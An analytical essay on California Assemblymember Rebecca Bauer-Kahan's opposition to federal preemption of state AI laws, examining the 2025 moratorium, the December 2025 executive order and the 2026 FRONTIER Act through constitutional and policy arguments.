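# Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's opposition to federal preemption of state AI laws

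## Federal preemption and the attempts to override state AI laws in 2025 and 2026

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan is a Democratic member of the California State Assembly and chairs its Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Her AI bills cover automated decision systems (software that makes or helps make decisions about people, such as whom to hire or rent to), companion chatbots (which simulate a continuing personal relationship with the user), and the data developers use to train AI models. Since May 2025 she has opposed a series of federal proposals that would stop California and other states from regulating AI.

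### What preemption is

Preemption is the displacement of state law by valid federal law, which the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution makes supreme. Congress can preempt state law expressly in a statute. Courts can also find preemption that Congress never spelled out, either because a state law conflicts with a federal one or because federal rules are so pervasive that they fill a whole field. Even then, the field tends to be narrow. For example, courts held that the Atomic Energy Act displaces state laws on building and operating nuclear plants, and state laws motivated by fear of radiation, but many other state laws on the plants survived (Bullock 2025, *AI Federalism*).

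A federal rule can be a floor or a ceiling for state law. The federal minimum wage is a floor, so a state may require employers to pay more but not less. Federal law on medical devices works as a ceiling, so a state may not impose a requirement "different from" the federal one, even a stricter one. If Congress required AI companies to report serious accidents within fifteen days and California required reports within three, California's deadline would stand only if the federal rule were a floor.

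Congress can also forbid state rules without replacing them. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 stopped states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services" while reducing federal regulation of them. States kept their laws on lost luggage, airport zoning and many other matters. The effect of any preemption proposal therefore depends on which state laws it would override and what federal rules, if any, would replace them.

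### The moratorium of 2025

The first attempt would have blocked nearly all state AI regulation without setting federal rules in its place. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in a reconciliation bill, a type of budget bill that the Senate can pass by simple majority. The moratorium would have stopped states and their subdivisions from enforcing any law or regulation "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce". This proposal brought Bauer-Kahan into the federal dispute, through a joint letter to Congress that month.

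As worded, the House moratorium would have let states keep their AI statutes on the books but barred officials from enforcing them for a decade. The main exception was for "generally applicable" laws, meaning laws that do not single out AI. A state could still have prosecuted a chatbot company under its ordinary fraud statute, but it could not have enforced a law written specifically for chatbots. Bullock acknowledges disputes over the text's exact scope but concludes that the moratorium would have all but eliminated targeted state regulation of AI.

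In the Senate, the moratorium became a "temporary pause". Its supporters cut it from ten years to five, added exceptions, and limited it to states that accepted new money from the Broadband Equity Access and Deployment (BEAD) Program, a federal fund for extending internet service. In principle, a state could have turned down the money and kept its laws. The Senate voted 99–1 for an amendment that removed the provision from the bill.

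That margin is a poor guide to senators' views on preemption in general. Many Republicans in Congress, and one or two influential Democrats, continued to call it a priority. On 20 November 2025, congressional Republicans tried to add a preemption provision to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. Congress passed the bill without the provision. Outside reconciliation, preemption needed seven Democratic senators' votes to overcome a filibuster. Bullock inferred that any future moratorium would have to be paired with real federal rules on AI.

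### The December 2025 executive order

Meanwhile, the White House was preparing to act without Congress. A draft executive order titled *Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy* leaked in the same week as the defense-bill attempt. It included a litigation task force and a threat to states' broadband funding, and both remained in the order President Trump signed on 11 December 2025.

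In the opening section of the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), the president objects to a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". Supporters and opponents of preemption both commonly use "patchwork" to describe AI rules that differ from state to state. The order instructs federal officials to use their existing powers against state laws and to ask Congress for a better means of doing so, but it does not itself repeal or suspend any state law.

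Section 3 of the order gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws inconsistent with the order's policy. That policy is one sentence favoring American AI dominance through a "minimally burdensome national policy framework", so the attorney general has a very wide choice of targets. The task force may argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful.

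Section 4 gave the secretary of commerce 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish an evaluation of existing state AI laws that identifies the "onerous" ones and those the task force should look at. The evaluation must at least identify laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs, and laws that may compel developers or deployers (companies that put a model to use) to disclose information in a way that violates the Constitution.

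Under section 5, a state with an onerous law on the Commerce Department's list becomes ineligible for BEAD "non-deployment" funds, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Separately, every federal agency must review its discretionary grants and determine whether it may require states not to enact conflicting AI laws. States that already have such laws would have to sign a binding agreement not to enforce them while receiving the grant. This condition could extend to any law that the task force has challenged in court, so a state could risk losing a grant before a judge had ruled on its law.

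The order also directs two independent agencies to address state AI laws. Once the Commerce Department publishes its list, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission is to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal disclosure standard for AI models that preempts conflicting state laws. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, had 90 days to issue a policy statement explaining when the federal ban on deception preempts state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs.

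Section 8(a) requires two White House advisers to draft a recommendation for a federal statute that preempts state AI laws in conflict with the order's policy. Section 8(b) exempts state laws on child safety, on AI computing and data center infrastructure (apart from generally applicable permitting reforms), on a state government's own purchase and use of AI, and on "other topics as shall be determined".

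These exceptions restrict only the content of the legislative recommendation. Section 8(b), which contains them, begins with the words "The legislative recommendation called for in subsection (a)", and sections 3, 4 and 5 have no matching exceptions. The White House could not propose that Congress preempt an otherwise lawful state law protecting children from companion chatbots, but the attorney general could still sue over it, the Commerce Department could still list it as onerous, and the state could still lose funding because of it. The only general protection is a standard clause in section 9 requiring officials to implement the order "consistent with applicable law", which protects a child-safety law no more than any other.

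### From the White House framework to the FRONTIER Act

In legislative recommendations published on 20 March 2026, the White House called for a "minimally burdensome national standard", repeating a phrase from the opening section of the order. The recommendations had no legal force unless Congress acted on them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, said the same day that they offered little protection, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

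On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft is 269 pages long, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). For three years, it would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not state laws on their use or deployment.

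Unlike the moratorium, this draft would impose federal duties on AI developers. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, which the draft defines as a foreseeable and material risk of death or injury to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) also described a companion document from Trahan's office that named some of the state laws affected. The draft would preempt California's AB 2013, which requires developers to post summaries of their training data, and part of SB 942, which covers content watermarking. The frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, which govern the most powerful models, would be "federalized", a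 term to which the draft gives no separate meaning.

The line between development and use matters a great deal for the subjects Bauer-Kahan legislates on. The law firm DLA Piper concluded in *US Federal*, its analysis of the draft, that state laws on companion chatbots would be unaffected. Laws on training data are much more exposed to preemption, as the inclusion of AB 2013 shows.

Critics said the draft would put a ceiling on state regulation. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads the group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would keep states from addressing new harms as the technology changed. His objection is fair for laws on model development, which the draft would preempt for three years. It is much weaker for laws on use, which the draft expressly exempts, although some critics said preemption would reach further in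 practice than the text suggested. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that within a week a leading House Democrat had also undercut the draft.

The sponsors then narrowed the June draft, reducing its preemption clause after seven weeks of feedback, according to a press release carried by Capitol Releases. On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the resulting FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925, which covers only one part of the June draft. Under section 9 of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), no state may "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas related to catastrophic risk: disclosure of how developers handle it, outside audits and verification, and the reporting of safety incidents.

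States would keep their generally applicable laws, their rules on state government's procurement and use of AI, and their laws protecting minors from harms from AI systems. They could also regulate companies and people who use AI, for example through consumer protection, civil rights or privacy law, as long as they put no substantive obligations on developers over the development, training, evaluation or release of models. The preemption clause itself protects child-safety laws, which makes that protection firmer than anything in the executive order.

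The bill covers a narrower subject than the June draft, but its section 9 has no three-year limit. The word "new" is also ambiguous. If it refers only to obligations that states enact after the federal law, existing state laws would survive. The sponsors evidently read it more broadly, since the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office lists California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two frontier safety laws that had already been enacted, among the clause's targets.

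### Where things stand in December 2026

Congress has not enacted any of these proposals. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee and also referred to the science committee. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September.

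The lawsuits have not settled much either. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which the president had singled out in the order for its ban on "algorithmic discrimination". On 14 May 2026, before any court ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on giving people notice. EPIC complained that it dropped many of the original safety and testing requirements. The administration thus got a weaker state law without having to win its case, though xAI's suit makes it hard to say how much the task force contributed.

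The FTC has not finished its policy statement. On 1 July, well past the order's deadline, the commission voted 2–0 to seek comment on a proposed version. Under the proposal, federal law impliedly preempts a law like Colorado's to the extent that the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether the implied preemption theory or the task force would produce a court ruling before Congress writes a statute. The funding conditions also rest on the president's order and any discretion that existing grant programs give federal agencies. Congress has passed no law making a state's money depend on its AI policy.

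Smith (2026) notes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the politics will change in January 2027, when Democrats are set to hold both chambers of Congress. On 19 November, Trahan published a new outline of the FRONTIER Act that calls for "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. The leading preemption bill would then set a minimum standard for states instead of a maximum. Its drafters would still have to settle who decides whether a state law is more protective.

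## The constitutional argument: may Washington forbid states to regulate AI?

Bauer-Kahan's constitutional case against the moratorium began with a joint letter that Members of the California Legislature (2025) sent to Speaker Mike Johnson and Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries on 20 May, two days before the House passed the moratorium. They copied California's House delegation, including Jay Obernolte, who released the Great American AI Act draft with Lori Trahan a year later. Of the 35 signatories, 30 sat in the State Assembly and five in the State Senate. IVN's *California Lawmakers Push Back on Federal AI Regulation Ban* (2025) named Bauer-Kahan as the lead author and reported that 32 signatories were Democrats and three were Republicans.

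Most of the letter concerns the harms of AI and the merits of state regulation. The constitutional argument takes up one paragraph and a footnote. The signatories wrote that the moratorium "appears to conflict" with the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states or the people the powers the Constitution does not give the federal government. They concluded that it was "likely unconstitutional". Bauer-Kahan's statement in the California State Assembly's *Bipartisan Coalition Defends California's Role in Responsible AI Innovation* mentioned "our constitutional rights as states" but gave no legal reasoning.

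### The letter's argument

In outline, the signatories reasoned as follows:

1. Congress may not order a state to pass a law or to refrain from passing one.
2. Congress can validly preempt state law, but it does so by regulating private actors.
3. The moratorium regulates no private actors and puts no federal rule in place of the state laws it blocks.
4. The moratorium is therefore an order to the states, and likely unconstitutional.

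The signatories accepted that Congress could use its power over interstate commerce to regulate the people and companies that develop and use AI, and "thereby validly preempt state regulation". They objected to Congress blocking state laws without replacing them. Their concession matters a good deal for the later federal proposals, some of which contain federal rules.

### What *Murphy* decided

Under settled law, Congress may not order states to refrain from legislating. The Supreme Court first developed this rule, known as the anti-commandeering rule, in cases about orders to act. *New York v. United States* (1992) held that Congress could not make state legislatures regulate radioactive waste to federal standards, and *Printz v. United States* (1997) held that Congress could not make local police run background checks on gun buyers. The letter relies on *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), which applied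 the rule to an order not to act.

*Murphy* concerned the Professional and Amateur Sports Protection Act, a federal statute that barred states from authorizing sports betting but did not make betting itself a federal crime. New Jersey's voters approved betting at Atlantic City casinos and racetracks in 2011, and the legislature passed a law allowing it in 2012. The sports leagues sued and won. According to PolicyRisk, New Jersey then tried repealing part of its gambling ban, on the theory that a state that stops prohibiting something has not authorized it. The leagues sued again, and this time the Supreme Court struck down the federal provision. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that it was "as if federal officers were installed in state legislative chambers".

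The letter is stronger on this point than some of the scholarship that supports its position. Hung (2026) argues in *State Autonomy in AI Governance* that the moratorium was constitutionally vulnerable, but concedes that it may not have been commandeering in the formal sense, since it did not require states to enact or administer anything. That concession is unnecessary after *Murphy*, because ordering states not to enact laws is also commandeering.

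The moratorium's wording slightly weakens the letter's argument. The moratorium barred only the enforcement of AI laws, much as ordinary preemption does, so it looks somewhat less like federal control of state legislatures than the signatories suggested.

### The airline precedent

The harder question is what it means for Congress to regulate private actors. The Court said in *Murphy* that every form of preemption rests on a federal law that "regulates the conduct of private actors, not the States". Read alone, that sentence seems to make the moratorium invalid.

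The Court also had to explain the Airline Deregulation Act, whose preemption clause begins by providing that a state "may not enact or enforce a law". This is worded as an order to the states, much like the moratorium, but the Court accepted it, reasoning that the act in substance gives airlines "a federal right to engage in certain conduct subject only to certain (federal) constraints". Under its test, a federal law must be one that "imposes restrictions or confers rights on private actors", however Congress words it.

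In *Moratoria After Murphy*, Riggs, then a third-year student at Yale Law School, applies this reasoning to AI. He argues that a moratorium would give people and companies a federal right not to be subject to state AI laws. It doesn't matter that this right protects no particular conduct. The airline act also protects airlines from a kind of law, not from liability for a kind of conduct, since they are still liable under state law for breaking contracts, and probably for charging passengers of different races different fares. Congress could remove most of the doubt by declaring everyone immune from civil liability under state AI laws. Riggs thinks broad preemption without a federal standard would be a bad idea, but that Congress has the power to adopt it.

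This seems to me the most serious problem with the letter's use of *Murphy*.

The federal betting law required states to keep their prohibitions, so it gave casinos and bettors no new freedom. The moratorium would have immediately freed AI companies from state rules that had applied to them, and that freedom is easy to describe as a private right.

Defenders of the letter can reasonably answer that Congress could recast almost any order not to regulate as a private right to be left unregulated. If courts always accepted this, the rule against ordering states to refrain from legislating would invalidate little besides laws that stop states from permitting something, as the betting statute did. A court that disliked this result could also point out that the airlines' right was subject to federal constraints, whereas the moratorium imposed none specific to AI.

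### Whether Congress must supply a rule of its own

The signatories were right that the moratorium contained no federal standard. Obernolte did not really dispute this. IVN quoted him as saying that "no one wants this to go on for ten years" and that Congress needed to pass a comprehensive framework. But Congress had not yet passed one, so the legal question is whether it needs a federal standard in order to forbid states to regulate AI.

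Riggs argues that an express preemption clause does not need an accompanying regulatory scheme, and points out that the Supreme Court has never struck down such a clause for lacking one. He suspects that people have borrowed the supposed requirement from field preemption, in which judges infer from the extent of federal regulation that Congress meant to exclude the states. Judges don't need to infer this when Congress excludes the states expressly.

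He also cites examples of federal law displacing state law without setting up a regulatory scheme. The Civil Rights Act of 1866 gave citizens of every race the same right to make contracts, but created no federal system for making them. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), the Court struck down an Illinois rule on truck mudflaps because it burdened interstate commerce, although Congress had not legislated on mudflaps. If the Constitution alone can displace a state law without a federal rule to replace it, Congress should be able to do the same by statute.

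Another of Riggs's arguments is weaker. He imagines a valid federal law on drug labels that preempts state labeling laws, then supposes that Congress repeals the federal labeling duties but keeps the preemption clause. He says the clause has surely not become an order to the states. But the signatories' point was that such duties are what make a law a regulation of private actors, so he assumes what he needs to prove.

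Hung replies that courts have often wanted either a comprehensive federal scheme or a clear signal that uniformity justifies displacing state law. He adds that the Supreme Court has never directly considered a federal law that suspends state authority over an emerging field instead of supplementing it. Both points leave room for a challenge. The demand for clarity would probably help less than he hopes, though, because the purpose of a ban on enforcing "any law or regulation" on AI is clear. The Internet Tax Freedom Act, which restricted state taxation of the internet, is also a difficult precedent for him. He distinguishes it as part of a coherent federal policy, but on his own account it survived judicial review.

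In a footnote on this point, the letter's signatories cite *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) as holding that the Supremacy Clause "requires a substantive federal law to preempt state legislation". They give the volume of the Supreme Court's reports as 556 instead of 555, and the cited page, 585, appears to be in Justice Clarence Thomas's separate opinion, which does not state the Court's holding.

In Wyeth v. Levine, the Court held that federal drug-labeling law did not implicitly displace a Vermont patient's claim against a drug maker. It did not decide whether Congress may expressly displace state law without regulating the subject itself. Justice Thomas objected that judges were inferring preemption from the general purposes of federal laws instead of their text. An express moratorium on state AI laws, passed by both houses, would have met that objection.

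"Likely unconstitutional" was therefore too strong. The signatories had a respectable argument that no court has tested, and the existing precedents favor Congress.

### Broadband money and the 2026 draft

The signatories had also complained that the moratorium "bears no relationship to the budget". Under the Senate's Byrd Rule, senators can have non-budgetary provisions removed from a reconciliation bill. IVN reported that Senator John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, expected the House text to fail for this reason. Tying the moratorium to new broadband money connected it to the budget. It also meant that the letter's constitutional argument largely no longer applied, because states could refuse the money.

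A challenge would then have depended on the limits of Congress's power to attach conditions to federal money. *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* (2026), an essay on the Harvard Law Review's website, lists the requirements: Congress must authorize the condition, which must relate to the program's purpose and be clear enough for states to make an informed choice. The Supreme Court has also forbidden conditions that leave states no real choice, as when Congress threatened to withhold their existing Medicaid funding.

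In the Senate's version, Congress itself would have authorized the condition, and the money was new. California's best objection would have been that its AI laws have little to do with extending internet service. That objection is reasonable, but it does not depend on *Murphy*.

The letter's argument is even weaker against the Great American AI Act draft, because the draft imposes duties on large developers, and the signatories said this kind of federal regulation could validly preempt state law. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* described the draft as banning states from "crafting or enforcing" laws. Although that sounds like commandeering, the airline act contains the same kind of wording.

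The draft requires only the largest developers to publish a risk framework, so a smaller company could escape state rules on development without having to publish one. The objection still applies if every displaced state rule needs a federal replacement. The letter does not clearly make that claim, and Riggs's point about the lack of a supporting Supreme Court decision also applies here.

### The executive order

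The December 2025 executive order raises a different problem because the president issued it without Congress. On 12 December, the day after he signed it, Bauer-Kahan called it "legally dubious and morally indefensible" in an emailed statement quoted in GovTech's *Lawmakers Threaten Legal Fight Over AI Executive Order*. She promised to fight "this unconstitutional overreach". In KQED's *Trump's AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates* (2025), she described the order as an attack on "states' constitutional authority" to protect their residents.

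Neither statement gives a legal theory. The obvious one is that a president alone cannot preempt state law, and it has support beyond California Democrats. According to LAist's *Trump seeks to preempt state AI laws via an executive order*, Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, wrote that an executive order "doesn't/can't preempt state legislative action", though Congress theoretically could. Thomas's opinion in *Wyeth* would have been more useful to Bauer-Kahan here than it was in May, because the order has no new statutory text behind it.

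Bauer-Kahan is right about presidential power, but the executive order does not by itself override any state law, so it is less sweeping than her statement implies. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) called it a "pressure-and-positioning instrument". Whether it is unconstitutional overreach depends on which parts officials carry out and how.

The grant conditions are the most vulnerable part. The executive branch cannot impose a condition that Congress has not authorized, so whether it can withhold money depends on the statute behind each grant. Some statutes may give agencies enough discretion, and the firm expected this to vary by program. It also doubted that the Federal Communications Commission has authority over AI models, which look more like "information services" than the telecommunications it regulates.

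The lawsuits are much easier to justify. A president may tell the Justice Department to sue, and a judge then decides whether the state law stands. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that creating the task force does not displace any state law and that the government still needs a court to grant an injunction.

To win, the department needs an existing legal ground. David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, suggested that the federal government could override state AI laws because it has the power to regulate interstate commerce, but the Constitution gives that power to Congress. Without a statute from Congress, the task force has to rely on the "dormant" Commerce Clause, a doctrine under which courts strike down state laws that discriminate against interstate commerce or burden it far more than their local benefits justify.

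That is a difficult case to make. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's rules on pork against a challenge over their effects on farmers in other states. *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* argues that the order relies on an outdated view of the internet. In *Pataki* (1997), a federal court struck down a New York law on online material partly because publishers could not tell which users were in New York. Companies can now locate their users and change a product state by state.

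Davis Wright Tremaine is more cautious about AI. Locating a user is simple, but some state requirements might force a developer to change the model that everyone uses, and a court would then have to weigh that burden against the local benefits. A company can turn on chatbot protections for Californians alone much more easily than it can train a separate model for them, so the commerce argument threatens laws on how developers build models more than laws on companion chatbots. A duty to post a summary of training data falls in between, as it requires no change to the model. It could face a First Amendment challenge as compelled speech, but the same limit would apply to a similar federal law.

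California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, held off on challenging the order in court. "We don't sue until there's action that we can take," he said on the day of Bauer-Kahan's statement, according to KQED. His office had already sued the Trump administration 49 times that year, so he was not generally reluctant to sue. An order telling officials to prepare lawsuits and review grants gives a state little to ask a judge to stop, whereas a withheld grant would give it a concrete injury. Bonta's caution is compatible with Bauer-Kahan's view of the order, but it suggests that she spoke confidently before the state had a case it could bring.

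The order could still influence states even if judges overturned all of it. Adam Billen of Encode, an AI safety nonprofit, told NPR that states would fear a federal attack even then. Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI anyway. On 15 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging in his office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the company had developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards.

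### The first court cases

On 24 April 2026 the Justice Department asked to join xAI's suit against Colorado, its first intervention in a case over state AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department argued that Colorado violated the Equal Protection Clause by requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact while exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity. This argument would apply to any government, so it does not test Bauer-Kahan's claim, and its success would not establish that Washington can forbid states to regulate AI.

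Colorado replaced the law before the court reached the merits. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* reported that a judge put the matter on hold after xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general jointly asked for a pause.

A Minnesota case has produced a ruling, but it also did not address preemption. xAI sued on First Amendment grounds on 27 July 2026 to block the state's ban on "nudification" technology, which creates realistic images of intimate body parts that were not in the original picture. On 4 September a federal judge refused a preliminary injunction, mainly because xAI had waited three months after the law passed and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reported that the judge also found "without hesitation"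 that the balance of interests favored the state. Minnesota can enforce its ban while xAI appeals.

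## The policy argument: present harms, federal inaction and the patchwork objection

Most of the May 2025 letter argues that it could be a mistake for Congress to stop states from regulating AI, even if it has the power to do so, as does most of what Bauer-Kahan has said in her own name. The case has four parts: AI is already hurting people, Congress has not protected them, regulation is compatible with innovation, and state laws give Congress something to copy.

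### Harms that have already happened

Members of the California Legislature listed harms for which states "would no longer be able to devise solutions" under the moratorium. In February 2024, deepfake nude images of 16 eighth-graders circulated at a California middle school. Companion chatbots posed as licensed medical professionals, began sexual relationships with children and encouraged them to harm themselves. The Wall Street Journal found that a Meta chatbot with the voice of the actor John Cena would take part in a graphic sexual scenario with a user who claimed to be a 14-year-old girl.

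Bauer-Kahan's own list of harms, in a December 2025 statement published by KQED, focuses more on adults. She wrote that these risks "aren't theoretical" and named nudification apps that victimize women, artists who lose their livelihoods "without notice", deepfakes used for harassment and fraud, and discrimination in housing, employment and lending.

The evidence for these harms is uneven. The middle school case is clear enough. The signatories also described a child who killed himself after his AI girlfriend repeatedly urged him to "come home" to her, but the New York Times article they cite is headlined "Can A.I. Be Blamed for a Teen's Suicide?", and the order of events doesn't establish that the chatbot caused his death. They also said AI algorithms normalize sexual violence by feeding violent pornography to boys, citing a factsheet and an opinion piece. On harm to artists, Katzenberger,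 Mui and Ventura (2025) reported in *Hollywood's AI copyright frustrations boil over* on a joint hearing that Bauer-Kahan's committee held at Stanford that December. The president of the Animation Guild said that Los Angeles was "bleeding out", but that AI was making the problem worse rather than causing it.

General laws against fraud and discrimination apply whether or not someone uses software, and the moratorium would have left them in place. A supporter of preemption can therefore accept all these harms and still deny that states need AI laws to deal with them. But general laws have gaps. California has made it a crime to use AI to generate sexually explicit images of people without their consent, and it bars health care networks from letting AI decide medical necessity in place of doctors. KSL's *AI regulation ban meets opposition from state attorneys general* gave both as examples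 of laws the moratorium would have blocked.

The argument from present harms is therefore strong against the moratorium but weaker against the 2026 bills. Most of the harms on both lists come from how people use AI, and the bills leave states most of their power over that use.

Artists are the main exception, because their complaint is about how developers train models. They are also the group a state can help least. Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at UC Berkeley, told the Stanford hearing that federal copyright law limits what states can do, and that she and her colleagues expected courts to strike down Bauer-Kahan's bill on training data. Bauer-Kahan disagreed. "The companies are going to sue on any bill I do," she told the reporters, adding that she stood on strong grounds "as it relates to states' rights". That doesn't really answer Samuelson's objection, which rests on a long-standing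 federal copyright statute.

### Waiting for Congress

Early in 2025, before the House proposed the moratorium, Bauer-Kahan held a press conference to reintroduce her bill on automated decisions. She said President Trump's stance on AI had changed "the dynamic for the states". "It is on us more." According to The Markup's *California Is Considering 30 New AI Regulations. Trump Wants None*, she pointed to his repeal of a Biden executive order influenced by the AI Bill of Rights, whose principles include the right to know when AI makes important decisions about you. She also mentioned that the AI Civil Rights Act had stalled in Congress.

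Bauer-Kahan was largely right about federal inaction. Congress passed the Take It Down Act of 2025, which makes it a crime to share AI-generated revenge porn, but has still not passed a general AI law. California legislators said at the Stanford hearing that waiting for federal rules was not an option (Miller, 2025, *Calif. lawmakers push for AI regulations after Trump threatens preemption*).

Supporters of preemption mostly agree that Congress has been too slow. "No one believes that AI should be unregulated," Obernolte said at a House hearing reported by IVN. He thought Congress should do the regulating and needed to "get its act together". On this view, AI is a national problem, and delay by Congress doesn't justify state regulation.

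The case for federal oversight is most convincing for catastrophic risks. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, opposes broad preemption but thinks states lack the capacity to oversee the most powerful models. Illinois, for example, requires audits of frontier developers, but the companies pay their own auditors and the law gives the state no explicit power to write detailed rules. Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their customers the least trouble. The case for federal oversight is much less convincing for deepfakes in schools, which a state can ban without special technical capacity.

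State laws also give companies a reason to want a federal law, and they would have less reason if Congress removed the state laws first. Collin McCune, who runs government affairs for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that Trump's order "creates space for builders to focus on innovation while Congress finishes the job". KQED's report lists his firm among companies that had spent tens of millions of dollars to block or weaken congressional action. That spending is a good reason to doubt that Congress would pass a federal framework once the state laws were gone.

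### Regulation and innovation

The May signatories rejected the idea that AI companies need an unregulated environment. They wrote that "robust regulation" had helped the United States dominate world markets "from space exploration to pharmaceuticals". They called California's approach "light-touch" and pointed out that the state is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. In the California State Assembly's press release, Bauer-Kahan said California had shown that "thoughtful regulation can protect consumers while fostering a thriving AI ecosystem".

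Space and pharmaceuticals show that a heavily regulated industry can lead the world, but not that regulation helped it do so. They are also odd examples for a defense of state power. Federal agencies license rocket launches and approve new drugs for the whole country, so supporters of a single national rulebook for AI could cite both industries too.

The figure of 32 companies out of 50 is even weaker evidence. The signatories themselves say California had passed several of its main AI measures only the year before, so those measures can hardly explain where the companies settled. Matt Regan of the Bay Area Council, a business group, pointed instead to the region's venture capital and talent. Headquarters are also a poor measure of the laws' effects, since a company that left California would usually still have to follow the state's rules to sell there. Better measures would be how many startups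 gave up, which products companies withheld from Californians, and how much companies spent on compliance.

Opponents have offered limited evidence on cost. The Chamber of Progress, another business group, estimated that companies might have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars to comply with anti-discrimination bills in three states, including California. The estimate doesn't include what people would gain from facing less discrimination. Regan complained of "over engineered protections and audits" that made the technology useless. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, warned that rules specific to one city or state "drive people to other locations".

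Bauer-Kahan answers that legislators have every reason to be careful. "We're not going to do anything that is going to tank an industry" so important to the state's economy, she said, according to IVN. Her point has some support, since Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed bills on self-driving trucks and AI testing in 2024 partly because he thought they could hinder innovation. But California's politicians answer to Californians, and a small Ohio company that has to follow their rules has no vote there.

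### States as laboratories

The signatories also quoted the Supreme Court's description of states as "laboratories for devising solutions to difficult legal problems" and said state laws could serve as templates for federal ones.

Later events have supported this claim better than the others. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the Great American AI Act draft would "elevate" leading state laws on transparency, auditing and whistleblowers to national standards. Bullock found that parts of the draft's transparency section came almost word for word from SB 53, Scott Wiener's frontier safety law in California, which had been in force for only about five months. Bauer-Kahan's own bill on automated decisions had not become law by early 2025, but Consumer Reports counted roughly a dozen states that had passed or were considering similar bills.

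States can also learn which rules don't work. Bullock notes that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a minimal, general account of its safety practices, and that California has no realistic way to demand more. The federal draft would let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for these documents. Under the moratorium, California could not have enforced SB 53, which exposed the problem.

The usual reply is that AI products cross state lines, so one state's experiment affects everyone. Stanford's AI Index suggested that the AI safety bill Newsom vetoed could have shaped AI governance in the US and abroad, much as European Union rules do. Vice President JD Vance had a similar worry about California. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Federal proposal to bar state AI regulations hits bipartisan resistance in Minnesota* (2025) reported that he opposed the state's "progressive regulations to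 control artificial intelligence" but sympathized with Tennessee senators who wanted to protect Nashville musicians. He said he could go both ways on the moratorium.

Like the Commerce Clause argument against state AI laws, this objection is fair mainly for laws that would make a developer change the model everyone uses. Another weakness of the laboratory argument is that the signatories listed laws California had passed but cited no evidence that any of them had reduced the harm it was aimed at. In May 2025 most of those laws were too new for anyone to know whether they had worked.

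### The case for one national rule

Jung (2026) notes in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that President Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" to replace the patchwork of state laws in November 2025, a month before his executive order. House Republicans had made a similar argument for the moratorium that May. The budget bill set aside $500 million to help the federal government adopt AI, which one of them called "nonsensical" if "1,000 different pending bills" in state legislatures became law.

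The burden of state AI laws is much smaller than the number of pending bills suggests. According to the National Conference of State Legislatures, 38 states adopted about 100 AI laws in 2025. Many state AI laws don't apply to AI developers. Wisconsin requires political ads to disclose AI-generated content, for example, and North Dakota bars AI from serving as a teacher in distance learning.

Contradictory rules are a more serious problem than a large number of rules. At a panel on 1 December 2026, Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He said inconsistent rules would cost smaller businesses most and might lead some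 services to leave a state.

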